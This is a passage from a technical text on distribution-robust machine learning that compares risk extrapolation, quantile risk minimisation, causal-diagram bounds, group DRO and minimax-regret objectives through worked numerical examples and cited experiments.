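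Weights of −9 and 10 give a mismatch rate of 110%, so the probability that colour and label match would be −10%, which is impossible for any data source. A weighted sum of probabilities can fall below zero when some weights are negative, so the REx objective may guard against test domains that cannot exist. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives an example with two independent binary inputs and four training domains. The probability that the first input is 1 is either 0.4 or 0.6, and for the second it is either 0.1 or 0.9. With k = 0.5, extrapolation takes the first probability up to 0.8, which is valid, and the second up to 1.7. The same limit on the weights can therefore keep one feature's probabilities valid while allowing impossible values for another.

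REx extrapolates the frequencies of outcomes, just as group DRO interpolates them, and neither covers outcomes that no training domain contains. Domain C of the running example, where the outcome is always 2, is therefore not an extrapolation from A and B in REx's sense. Weights of −1 on A and 2 on B give a mean of 2, but only by assigning "probability" −1 to the outcome 0 and 2 to the outcome 1. At t = 0.5 this combination has a risk of 0.25, while the risk in C is 2.25.

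Bellot and van der Schaar describe the allowed shifts as directions. If the training domains differ in the mean of some variable, affine combinations (weighted sums whose weights add to one and may be negative) can move that mean further in the same direction, but they can't move a mean that all the training domains share. In simulations, they shifted an input, a hidden variable or the outcome itself. A relative of REx, which equalises the gradients of the risks instead of the risks, kept a stable error as each shift grew, as long as the training domains already differed in the shifted variable. A causal predictor's error was stable only when the input shifted. Their description helps in choosing which domains to collect, but it is loose as a guarantee because a combination with the right mean may still have the wrong risk, as in domain C.

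### The variance penalty and what equal risks prove

In practice, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* recommends a smoother objective, V-REx, which adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

minimise over f: Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

At β = 0, training gives each domain equal weight. Increasing β forces the risks towards equality, as does increasing k in the earlier objective. The paper found the variance version simpler and more stable to train.

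The two objectives reduce reliance on colour in different ways. A predictor that follows colour on a random fraction p of the images and shape on the rest has errors of 0.25 − 0.15p and 0.25 − 0.05p in the two training domains. The earlier objective is linear in p, so its minimiser switches abruptly from all colour to all shape at k = 0.5. The variance of the two errors is 0.0025p², and V-REx is minimised at p = 40/β once β exceeds 40. At β = 400 the predictor still follows colour on a tenth of the images, with a test error of 0.315. Under both objectives, relying less on colour raises the training errors, which the group DRO objective rules out. In the paper's own runs, β = 100 gave the lowest worst-case training risk, and larger penalties made performance more even across domains but raised the training risks.

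V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7% on Colored MNIST, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. The paper notes that some results in this comparison came from tuning on the test set. On four standard benchmark datasets, with models selected using only the training domains, V-REx performed about as well as ERM.

The paper also proves that equal risks can identify a causal relationship. It assumes that the inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome, that domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the outcome is equally hard to predict at every input. To see how the argument works, suppose Y = γX plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², and the predictor is bX. In a domain where an experimenter sets X to the value x, the risk is

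(γ − b)²x² + σ².

Setting X to 1 in one domain and −1 in another gives equal risks for every b, so two domains may not be enough to distinguish the causal predictor from the others. A third domain with x = 2 has a different risk unless b = γ. With several inputs, setting two risks equal gives a quadratic equation in x, which has at most two solutions. Three different interventions on every input are therefore enough to rule out every linear predictor except the causal one.

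A second theorem does not assume linearity, but it requires equal risks under all possible interventions on the inputs, which means infinitely many domains. Both theorems apply to predictors whose true risks are exactly equal, so neither covers a finite penalty applied to finite data. This is presumably why Rosenfeld and colleagues write that the proposed algorithm has no formal guarantee.

If some domains are noisier than others, the causal predictor has unequal risks and REx will move away from it, a failure discussed in the next section. Similarly, Bellot and van der Schaar explain that an unobserved variable affecting both inputs and outcome leaves an irreducible error, whose size may change between domains. Equal risks then no longer indicate a causal predictor.

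Equal risks can also mean equally bad predictions. In a simplified version of an example from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a model must guess a yes-or-no label without any useful input. In the two training domains, 60% and 80% of the labels are yes. Under group DRO, the model always guesses yes, with errors of 0.4 and 0.2, and would have an error of 0.9 in a domain where only 10% are yes. Only tossing a fair coin equalises the risks, with an error of 0.5 in every domain. The coin toss has the lowest worst-case error if a new domain could have any share of yes labels, but always guessing yes does better if new domains resemble the training domains.

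### A repeated game

The one-shot objectives reveal little about whether extrapolation is harder than interpolation, because in both the learner only has to minimise the largest of m quantities. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore study a game with many rounds. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, the adversary picks weights on a known list of domains, and the learner incurs a loss equal to the risk on the resulting combination. After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor for the same sequence of combinations. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single predictor chosen with hindsight.

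In the running example, ERM plays the average of B's share in all the rounds so far. Suppose every test domain is A and ERM starts at t = 0.5. Its loss is 0.25 in the first round, and it plays 0 from then on. A learner that always plays the worst-case predictor has a loss of 0.25 in every round, so its cumulative regret after T rounds is T/4. Rosenfeld and colleagues object to repeated worst-case play because a sensible learner would adapt after seeing the same mild domain a hundred times.

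The first result concerns interpolation, where the weights are non-negative. Against the worst sequence of mixtures, every learner has a cumulative regret of at least a constant times log T, and ERM attains this rate. The constant depends on how strongly the domains pull the parameters in different directions, but not directly on the number of domains. The rate would be the same if the adversary could use any strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), so knowing that all future domains will be mixtures of a short, known list does not improve it. The paper describes this as surprising.

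The problem becomes much harder computationally when the adversary can use negative weights. If the adversary can respond to each prediction, no algorithm can guarantee that cumulative regret grows more slowly than T. If it must fix the whole sequence in advance, slower growth is possible but NP-hard to achieve, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The proof shows that a learner who could achieve slower growth efficiently could also approximate the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, a problem already known to be intractable.

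The number of rounds needed rises less sharply. Cumulative regret against the adversary that plans in advance must grow at least as fast as √T. A noisy variant of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total loss before minimising it, attains this rate if it has access to a routine for minimising non-convex functions. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.01 per round takes about 650 rounds at the log T rate and 10,000 at the √T rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the statistical gap is not too large and that ERM, or its noisy variant, is minimax-optimal for both tasks, meaning that no method has a better rate against the worst sequence.

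This supports ERM less strongly than it may seem to. The learner incurs its loss on each test domain before seeing that domain and retraining, while someone who deploys a model once cannot retrain. On Colored MNIST, ERM's loss is 0.90 in its first test domain. If it then retrains on all three domains equally, the average mismatch rate is 40% and it switches to using shape, so the loss in later rounds is moderate. A single disastrous round hardly affects the regret over a long sequence, even though it may be the only round that matters to a hospital.

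The hardness results allow every combination of risks within the bound on the weights, including those that match no real distribution. In the proof for the responsive adversary, one of the combined losses falls without limit as the parameter grows, though both original losses are squared errors and can't be negative. An adversary confined to real probability distributions might be easier to handle. The results for interpolation also assume strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues take their findings partly as evidence against the model. ERM is optimal in it but often fails in practice, so they suspect that reweighting the training domains, with or without negative weights, doesn't correctly describe how new domains arise.

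### Domains drawn at random

A different premise is that the training and test domains are all random draws from one large population of domains. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, build on it. Write Q for the distribution over domains. For a given predictor, the risk on a new domain is then a random number, and one can ask for a level that it will probably not exceed. Quantile risk minimisation chooses f to minimise the smallest r for which

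Pr over e drawn from Q of [R_e(f) ≤ r] ≥ α.

At α = 0.9 with a thousand candidate hospitals, the objective is the risk level that 900 of them stay within. At α = 1 it is the worst case over everything Q can produce, and at α = 0.5 it is the median. (A larger α means more caution here, unlike the α of the cap in the previous section.) At α = 0.9, the quantile ignores how high the risk is in the remaining hundred hospitals, so someone who worries about those is better served by the average risk across the worst cases.

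This premise also limits how likely a new domain is to exceed the largest observed risk. If a predictor is fixed in advance and m domains are drawn independently from Q, a further domain drawn the same way is as likely as any other to have the highest risk of the m + 1. The chance that it exceeds the previous maximum is therefore at most 1/(m + 1), which is one in three for two domains and one in a hundred for 99. This bound requires no mixture assumption, but the m domains must be separate from those used to train the predictor, because training lowers the risks on its own domains.

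Since Q is unknown, Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of risks from the training domains. They place a smooth bump around each risk and add the bumps, which leaves some probability beyond the largest training risk. As α approaches 1, this tail dominates, and they prove that the method favours predictors with equal risks, as REx does. Under further conditions, it recovers the causal predictor.

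On Colored MNIST, the choice between colour and shape depends heavily on the assumed tail of the error distribution. The training errors for colour are 0.10 and 0.20, so a normal distribution fitted to them has mean 0.15 and sample standard deviation 0.07. Its α-quantile exceeds 0.25, the error for shape, when α is above about 0.92, and the method then prefers shape. But two domains are too few to show that the distribution is normal, and the test error of 0.90 lies more than ten standard deviations above the fitted mean. The method would therefore make the right choice even though the fitted distribution gives the actual test domain almost no probability.

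Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of examples in each both grow, without assumptions about the type of shift. They acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many domains. They report that the method outperformed leading alternatives on Colored MNIST and on datasets from two standard benchmark collections. The premise seems most natural for applications like camera traps, where there are many sites and new ones are chosen in much the same way as the old. It is harder to defend with three hospitals, or when a new scanner is released after training.

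### Bounds from a causal diagram

Background knowledge can replace both the mixture assumption and the random draw. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a method in which the user supplies a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which, and a list of the mechanisms that may differ between each training domain and the test domain. The method then computes the largest risk a given classifier could have on any test domain consistent with the diagram and the training data.

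To do this, the method builds a generative model of each domain from neural networks, one for each variable. Where the user says that two domains share a mechanism, the corresponding networks share their parameters. The method fits these models to the training data and adjusts whatever remains free in the test domain to maximise the classifier's risk. With unlimited data, this gives a tight bound, equal to the classifier's highest risk in any test domain the assumptions allow.

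One of their examples has twelve binary inputs. Ten cause the outcome, one has a correlation with it that varies across domains, and one is an effect of the outcome whose relationship to it is the same in every domain.

| Classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in one test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and unstable correlate | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
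| Stable effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Of these three, group DRO over the two sources would select the first, whose largest source error is 4%. Its worst error over all the test domains the diagram allows is about 90%. The third classifier's worst error over the same domains is about 5%, the lowest any classifier can achieve under the assumptions. The causal predictor's error is stable across domains but higher than necessary, so stability alone does not make a predictor the best robust choice.

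In the diagram for Colored MNIST, only the colouring may change. Jalaldoust and colleagues found worst-case errors of about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO over the two training domains, and 0.65 for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every domain. A greyscale classifier had a worst-case error of 0.25.

They also turned the bound into a training method. The method starts with a random classifier, generates data from the allowed test domain where that classifier does worst, retrains, and repeats. In the first generated domain, green digits nearly always had the label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The worst domain for that classifier reversed the association. The next classifier, trained on data from both domains, ignored colour and reached an error of about 0.25. Each retraining step minimises the largest risk over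 the datasets generated so far, which is group DRO with domains derived from the diagram.

Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that the comparison with the other methods is unfair, because only their method was given the diagram. Group DRO over the four colour-and-label cells reaches the same 0.25 in theory, but it also depends on someone specifying that the link between colour and label could change. The diagram can express more than a list of groups can, for instance that a mechanism matches one training domain and not another. The user must also specify more, and if they wrongly mark a mechanism as stable, the bound may fail in the test domain with no sign of the problem in the training data.

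## When one domain is intrinsically harder

Group DRO compares domains by their risks, but training can lower only part of a domain's risk. The rest remains because the inputs don't fully determine the labels. For example, two pathologists may disagree about the same blurred slide, and how long a transplanted kidney lasts depends partly on events after the operation. If outcomes at one hospital are less predictable than elsewhere, that hospital may have the highest risk under every reasonable predictor. The worst-case objective then gives that hospital the most weight, even when the model can hardly improve there.

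### What a domain's risk consists of

Let N_e be the noise floor of domain e, the lowest risk that any predictor could reach there, and let F be the set of predictors that the chosen model can represent. The risk of a trained predictor f is then

R_e(f) = N_e + [min over g in F of R_e(g) − N_e] + [R_e(f) − min over g in F of R_e(g)].

The first bracket is the error from a limited model class, such as fitting a straight line to a curve. A richer model reduces it. The second bracket is the regret. If f was trained on domain e alone, the regret comes from limited data, and more data reduce it. A predictor used for several domains also has regret wherever it compromises between them.

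With squared error, the noise floor is the average variance of the outcome among cases with the same inputs. It therefore depends on which inputs are available. Adding a blood test as an input might explain some of the variation and lower the floor, but a larger model or more examples of the same kind cannot lower it.

In domain B of the running example, the noise floor is the variance d. There is no class error, because the model can choose t = 1. Suppose d = 2 and we fit B alone by averaging 100 of its outcomes. The expected squared error of that average is d/100 = 0.02, so the expected risk is 2.02. Unlimited data would remove the 0.02 and leave the 2. Group DRO uses the total risk, so it prioritises B even though that risk can barely be reduced.

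### The running example with noise

The two risks, t² in A and (t − 1)² + d in B, are equal at t = (1 + d)/2. This point is the group DRO solution as long as d is below 1. At d = 1 the risks cross at t = 1, where B's risk is at its minimum. For larger d, B still has the higher risk at t = 1, and increasing t further would raise both risks, so the solution stays at t = 1.

| d | t | Risk in A | Risk in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
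|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The worst regret rises from 0.25 to 1 as d goes from 0 to 1. When d is 1 or more, the data from A have no influence on the solution. Training on equal amounts of data from the two domains would give t = 0.5 for every d. Compared with that solution, group DRO at d = 1 lowers B's risk by 0.25 and raises A's by 0.75.

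The matching mixture shifts in the same way. When B makes up a share w of the mixture, the lowest risk any t can reach is w(1 − w) + wd. The first term comes from the disagreement between the domains and the second from the noise in B. For d up to 1, the sum is largest at w = (1 + d)/2. Group DRO trains on the mixture that is hardest to fit. Noise makes data hard to fit, so B gains weight for a reason unrelated to how much the model could learn from it.

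Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, give the general condition for such a takeover in linear regression. Let β_k be the best coefficients for domain k, σ_k² the mean squared error of that best fit, and Σ_k the average of XXᵀ over the domain's inputs. The risk of coefficients θ is

(θ − β_k)ᵀ Σ_k (θ − β_k) + σ_k²,

where the first term is the regret. Group DRO returns β_k itself, whatever this does to the other domains, if

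σ_k² ≥ max over l ≠ k of [(β_k − β_l)ᵀ Σ_l (β_k − β_l) + σ_l²].

The right-hand side is the highest risk that domain k's best predictor has in any other domain. In the running example it equals 1, so the condition becomes d ≥ 1. The same reasoning applies to any model, since no predictor can have a lower risk in k than the one best there. To check the condition in practice, one can train on the suspect domain alone and measure the risk on held-out data from every domain. If the suspect domain is still the worst, group DRO would select much the same predictor.

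The quantity σ_k² is the lowest error achievable within the model class, so it includes error from the limits of that class as well as noise. If the outcome is exactly the square of a standard normal input, the best straight line is flat and has a mean squared error of 2, although a quadratic would predict the outcome perfectly. Such a domain can dominate the objective just as a noisy one can, but here a richer model would remove the error.

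A flexible model that can recognise the domain avoids the conflict between A and B, but the objective still neglects A. Suppose the model can predict a in A and b in B. The largest risk is then the larger of a² and (b − 1)² + d, which is lowest at b = 1 with any a whose square is at most d. At d = 2, predicting 1.4 in A is as good as predicting 0. The objective gives no reason to improve A once its risk is below B's noise floor. (Large networks can instead drive the training loss close to zero even on noisy data, which creates a separate problem with small groups.)

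Unequal noise also weakens the guarantee that worst-case risk provides. Freni and colleagues consider domains with the same input distribution and constant noise variance. In that setting, the largest training risk also bounds the risk in any new domain whose mean outcome at each input is a weighted average of the training domains' means. For squared error, this bound can fail when the noise variance is not constant. In the running example with d = 1, a new domain with variance 3 and mean 0.5, which is between the means of A and B, has a risk of at least 3 for every t, three times the largest training risk.

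### A small gain for a large loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove with a two-distribution example that minimising the worst risk can leave a large regret. The outcome is always 0.1 in the first distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The learner must estimate the mean as either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

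| Estimate | Risk, first | Risk, second | Largest risk | Regret, first | Regret, second | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Group DRO selects the estimate 0.6 because its largest risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the estimate 0.3. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the risk in the second distribution by 0.03 but raises it in the first by 0.21. Both risks in the second distribution include a variance of 0.25 that neither estimate affects. Without this variance, the risks there would be 0.04 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.01 for the estimate 0.6. The largest risks across the two distributions would then be 0.04 and 0.25 respectively, so group DRO would select 0.3.

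The example also shows the difference between noise and class error. In the first distribution, the estimate 0.3 misses the outcome by 0.2, so its risk is 0.04, all of it class error. Its regret is still zero because the other candidate is further from the outcome.

The result does not depend on allowing only two candidates. If the learner could choose any number, group DRO would choose 0.5, the mean of the second distribution. At 0.5, the risk is 0.25 on the second distribution and 0.16 on the first, so the noisy distribution again determines the answer alone. The two-client example of Mohri and colleagues shows the same effect with cross-entropy loss.

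### Forcing the risks to be equal

Group DRO at least never selects a predictor when another has lower risk in every domain by a fixed margin, because switching to the other would lower the largest risk. Methods that require equal risks can select such a predictor. At d = 2, the risks are equal only at t = 1.5, where both are 2.25. Both are lower at t = 1, where the risk is 1 in A and 2 in B.

Risk extrapolation (REx) approaches this point as its penalty grows. In its minimax form, with weights allowed down to −k, the objective for t between 1 and 1.5 is

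(t − 1)² + 2 + k(3 − 2t),

where 3 − 2t is the gap between the risks. The minimum is at t = 1 + k until k reaches 0.5, and at t = 1.5 for any larger k. Every positive k therefore raises both risks above their values at t = 1. The values of k that favour shape on Colored MNIST, those above 0.5, would force full equality here.

The solution changes more gradually under the variance form of REx. At d = 2 it is t = (2 + 3β)/(4 + 2β), which rises from 0.5 when the penalty β is 0 and passes 1 when β exceeds 2. At β = 100, t is 1.48 and the risks are about 2.19 and 2.23.

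*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that REx cannot distinguish a domain that the model has underfitted from one that is inherently noisy, so it can make predictions equally bad in every domain. Shifting a model's capacity towards the domain with the highest risk helps only if doing so can lower that risk. The problem does not appear in Colored MNIST, because its label noise is the same in every domain.

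The paper explains the failure with a small causal model. In a simplified version with all coefficients equal to 1, an input X₁ causes the outcome, Y = X₁ + noise, and a second input X₂ is an effect of the outcome, X₂ = Y + noise. Write s₁², s_Y² and s₂² for the variances of X₁ and of the two noise terms. A predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has risk

(a + b − 1)² s₁² + (1 − b)² s_Y² + b² s₂².

If only s₂² differs between domains, equal risks require b = 0. Minimising the remaining risk then gives a = 1, which is the causal predictor. If only s_Y² differs, equal risks require b = 1, and minimising the remaining risk gives a = 0, so the predictor uses only the effect.

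Suppose, for example, that s_Y² is 1 in a quiet domain and 4 in a noisy one, and that s₂² is 9 in both.

| Predictor | Risk, quiet domain | Risk, noisy domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cause only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Group DRO (a = 9/13, b = 4/13) | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| Equal risks (a = 0, b = 1) | 9 | 9 |

Group DRO returns the predictor that is best for the noisy domain alone, although another predictor could have reached 0.9 on the quiet domain. Enforcing exact equality gives far worse results in both domains.

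Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires the best predictor to be the same in every domain, accepts X₁ as a feature because the best coefficient on it is 1 however noisy Y is. It rejects X₁ and X₂ together because the best coefficient on X₂ is then 0.10 in the quiet domain and 0.31 in the noisy one. According to the REx paper, IRM has the advantage because it requires only the average outcome, given the features, to agree across domains, and adding noise with mean zero leaves that average unchanged. REx assumes that the whole distribution of the outcome given its causes, including its spread, stays fixed.

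The paper also tested REx and IRM on simulated linear tasks that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed, with seven runs of each, and measured the squared error of the estimated weights. In one task, when the noise in the effects varied between domains, the error on the weights of the non-causal inputs was 0.008 for REx and 0.001 for IRM. When the noise in the outcome varied instead, the error was 19.15 for REx and 0.10 for IRM.

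IRM does not take the level of risk into account. If domains differ only in how often each input occurs, a model of limited capacity may perform badly on the rare inputs, and IRM does not correct this. REx outperformed IRM on versions of Colored MNIST with this kind of shift. It also did better on two simulated robot-control tasks where input shift and unequal noise both arise naturally, which the paper takes as a sign that robustness to input shift mattered more there. REx's failure in a linear model with strongly varying noise therefore does not settle which method to use on a given problem.

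### Experiments with unequal noise

Mo and colleagues varied the noise in simulated regression data from 100 groups with 1,000 examples each. They drew each group's coefficients at random, usually from a small ball and otherwise from a larger ball containing it. The noise variance in a group was p + σ²‖β_k‖², where p is the number of inputs, ‖β_k‖² is the squared length of the coefficient vector, and σ² is a multiplier they raised from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.125. With five inputs, the noise variance is 5 in every group at the lowest setting and can range from about 12 to 52 at the highest.

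At σ² = 0, group DRO gave the same solution as the method that minimises the largest regret. As σ² grew, the group DRO solution moved towards the noisier groups, and its worst regret on 10,000 new groups drawn in the same way rose substantially. The worst regrets of ERM, the regret-minimising method and the maximin method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann stayed roughly stable.

The design favours this result in two ways. First, the noise increases with the length of the coefficient vector, so the noisiest groups all lie on one side of the ball and pull the solution in the same direction. Noise spread evenly around the ball would presumably move the solution less. Second, group DRO does not minimise regret, so the experiment shows that the two objectives diverge under noise, but not which one a user should prefer.

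Their medical experiment started with real data on 41,799 kidney transplant patients at 100 US centres, each with between 210 and 1,255 patients. The task was to predict the time from transplant to graft failure or death. On the original data, all four methods had similar worst regrets, with ERM slightly ahead, even though the centres differed in how predictable their outcomes were. Mo and colleagues then added random noise to the outcomes at the centre with the largest total residuals. As the noise variance rose from 0 to 1 on the transformed outcome scale, group DRO's worst regret grew markedly faster than that of the other methods. The experiment confirms how the failure works, but the natural differences between these centres were too small to cause it.

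In an experiment in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) evaluate both objectives by raw error. The task is to summarise many variables by a few combinations of them and then reconstruct the originals. A summary shared across domains may reconstruct some of them badly, so one can minimise either the largest reconstruction error or the largest regret, which is how much a domain's error exceeds the error from its own best summary.

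They generated five domains with 20 variables each, whose variation lay in 10 dimensions, partly shared between domains. They added noise to each domain, with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.1, and then took 2,000 training observations. They fitted summaries with 10 and with 5 dimensions and measured the worst reconstruction error on new observations without the added noise. They repeated the procedure 25 times.

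In a summary with k dimensions, noise of variance σ_e² adds (20 − k)σ_e² to a domain's reconstruction error, whatever the summary. For k = 10 this is between 0 and 0.1, depending on the domain. Because the noise adds the same amount to the error of the domain's best summary, it cancels in the regret. With limited data the cancellation is only approximate, but the experimental results followed the theory closely. At k = 10 without noise, the regret objective gave nearly the same errors as minimising the largest reconstruction error. With noise, the regret objective performed about as well as before, while minimising the largest reconstruction error did worse. At k = 5 the two objectives gave different results even without noise, and the regret objective could still do better when the noise differed between domains.

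Minimising the largest error therefore gave a higher worst error on clean data than minimising the largest regret. This is stronger evidence against using raw risk than a comparison of regrets would be, but it depends on the test data being free of the added noise. The noise could represent, for example, a faulty sensor at one site, which distorts the training measurements without affecting what the user wants to know. If the noise were part of the quantity of interest, the test error should include it too.

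### The case for raw risk

The people a model serves bear its total error, including the part that no model could avoid. If a model misses 30% of tumours at one hospital and 5% at another, patients at the first are worse off even if no model could have missed fewer than 28% there. Someone who thinks the worst-off have the strongest claim to any improvement has a reason to minimise the largest risk and accept some loss elsewhere. On this view, group DRO's focus on noisy domains follows from the aim of helping the worst-off.

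Agarwal and Zhang describe an example where raw risk gives the more sensible answer. Three predictors have the following risks, with the small difference ε set to 0.01.

| Predictor | Risk, first domain | Risk, second domain | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising the largest regret selects f₂, whose risk is 0.01 lower than that of f₃ in the first domain but 0.5 higher in the second. Group DRO selects f₃, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. f₃ has high regret only because f₁ has zero risk in the first domain, and f₁ is useless in the second. Agarwal and Zhang suggest this can happen in practice when the best predictors for different domains vary greatly, perhaps through overfitting.

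A high noise floor may also reflect an injustice. If doctors order fewer tests for one group of patients, the model has less informative inputs for that group, and the lowest achievable risk is higher. Judging the model only by its regret would ignore this disadvantage, because regret subtracts the lowest achievable risk.

Some researchers define fairness as equal risk across groups. The REx paper notes that equality is then the goal, whereas REx uses it to generalise to new domains. But concern for the worst-off does not require equality. At d = 2, moving from t = 1 to t = 1.5 equalises the risks by raising both, and someone who cares about B has no reason to want that. Group DRO stops at t = 1, so it fits the priority view better than a strict equality rule does.

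Even so, group DRO implements an extreme form of priority. In the running example, a small increase in t lowers B's risk at the rate 2(1 − t) and raises A's at the rate 2t. At t = 0.9, A's risk rises nine times as fast as B's falls, and at t = 0.99 it rises 99 times as fast. When d is at least 1, group DRO still increases t all the way to 1, because B remains the worse domain throughout. Many people who would count B's losses two or three times as heavily as A's would stop well before that point.

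The objective also helps B very little. At d = 2, moving t from 0.5 to 1 lowers B's risk from 2.25 to 2 and quadruples A's, from 0.25 to 1. No further change in t can help B. A new measurement that explained half of the variation in B would reduce its risk by 1, four times the reduction from moving t, without raising A's risk. Concern for the people in a domain with a high noise floor is therefore a stronger reason to collect better inputs than to give the domain more weight in training. Where the noise comes from careless labelling, correcting the labels may be enough.

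The argument for raw risk also assumes that the measured loss corresponds to harm. If the model identifies a tumour correctly but the recorded label is wrong, the loss is high even though the prediction has not harmed the patient. Losses must also be comparable across domains. An error of one year in predicted graft survival may matter far more to a patient expecting three years than to one expecting twenty. Raw risk seems most defensible when the labels are reliable, the losses are comparable, and the model can still improve on the worst domain.

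## Subtracting a baseline from each domain's risk

When domains differ in how noisy they are, one can subtract from each domain's risk a baseline that includes the noise, and then minimise the largest remainder:

minimise over f: max_e [R_e(f) − b_e].

Each b_e is a constant. Słowik and Bottou used such constants to express how much error someone will accept in each group, whereas here they come from data. Setting every b_e to zero gives group DRO. Setting b_e to the lowest risk that any allowed predictor reaches on domain e gives minimax regret. Setting b_e to the risk on e of a reference predictor f₀, the same for all domains, makes the objective measure improvement over f₀.

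Minimax regret modifies minimax risk and is almost as old. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2022) credits it to the statistician L. J. Savage, who argued that one should judge the risk in a bad case against the lowest risk achievable in that case.

### The baselines in the running example

The adjusted risks in A and B are t² − b_A and (t − 1)² + d − b_B. They are equal at

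t = (1 + d + b_A − b_B)/2,

which is the solution if it lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise the solution is the nearer of those two values. Only the difference between the baselines matters, so an error common to both does no harm. At d = 1 the choices give:

| Baseline | b_A | b_B | t | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (group DRO) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest achievable risk (minimax regret) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
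| Risk of the reference t = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk of the reference t = 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.49 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Only the solution in the first row depends on d. Minimax regret gives t = 0.5 however noisy B is, because subtracting b_B from B's risk cancels the d they share. Using t = 0 as the reference also cancels the noise, but the solution is then t = 0 for every d. This is because t = 0 fits A perfectly, so any other t raises A's risk above its baseline, however much it helps B.

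For any reference between 0 and 1, the solution is likewise the reference itself. In *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026) prove a general version of this result for squared error when every domain is evaluated on the same inputs. The solution is the weighted average of the domains' best predictors that lies closest to the reference, so if the reference is already such an average, the method returns it unchanged.

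Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Choosing f₀ makes every adjusted risk zero, so the solution can never have a higher risk than f₀ on any training domain. A hospital group deciding whether to replace a model already in use may want exactly that. The maximin effects of Meinshausen and Bühlmann use a reference that always predicts zero, and for centred outcomes the improvement over it is the variance explained. (Work on text data uses trained models as references, which a later section covers.)

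With convex risks, each of these objectives is still equivalent to training on some mixture of the domains, because subtracting constants does not change which predictor minimises a weighted average. In the table, the mixture's weight on B equals t. At d = 1, group DRO is therefore equivalent to training on B alone, the zero reference to training on A alone, and minimax regret to training on both with equal weight.

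### The worst mixture for regret

Improvement over a fixed reference is linear in the mixture weights, so its worst case over mixtures is at a single group, as for raw risk. Regret needs a further step because the best predictor changes with the mixture. For any weights λ_e,

min over g of Σ_e λ_e R_e(g) ≥ Σ_e λ_e · min over g of R_e(g),

since one predictor for the whole mixture cannot do better on average than a separate best predictor for each domain. Subtract both sides from Σ_e λ_e R_e(f). The regret of f on the mixture is then at most the weighted average of its regrets on the domains, and so at most the largest of them. The same step applied to two mixtures instead of two domains shows that regret is a convex function of the weights. Freni and colleagues prove the result for squared error from Bauer's maximum principle, a general theorem about where convex functions reach their maximum.

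In the running example, the regret on a mixture with share w of B is (t − w)². It is zero at w = t, the mixture for which t is the best choice, and increases as the mixture moves towards either pure domain.

The difference between the regret on a mixture and the average of the domain regrets matters when the weights are limited. Suppose B's weight w cannot exceed 0.2. The regret on the mixture is (t − w)², and its worst value is lowest at t = 0.1. The average of the domain regrets is (1 − w)t² + w(t − 1)², and its worst value is lowest at t = 0.2. The regret on the mixture compares t with the best single number for the mixture, while the average compares it with the best number for each domain. Zhang and colleagues use the regret on the mixture, and Osama and colleagues use the average. The regret on the mixture seems the fairer comparison if nobody can tell at test time which domain an example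 comes from.

For regret, the guarantee also covers some domains that are not mixtures. The bound of Freni and colleagues applies to new domains whose mean outcomes are weighted averages of the training means. It holds for regret whatever the noise, provided that all domains have the same input distribution and the model class contains the weighted averages of the domains' best predictors. The domain with mean 0.5 and variance 3, which violated the bound on raw risk, has zero regret at t = 0.5. Its users still face a risk of 3, since zero regret means only that no other predictor would have done better.

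### Guarantees from a finite sample

Agarwal and Zhang assume that all the training data come from one distribution and that each possible test distribution reweights it by a known function whose values are at most B. A group that makes up a share p of the data fits this description, with weight 1/p on its own examples and zero on the rest. For the smallest group in Waterbirds, B is about 86.

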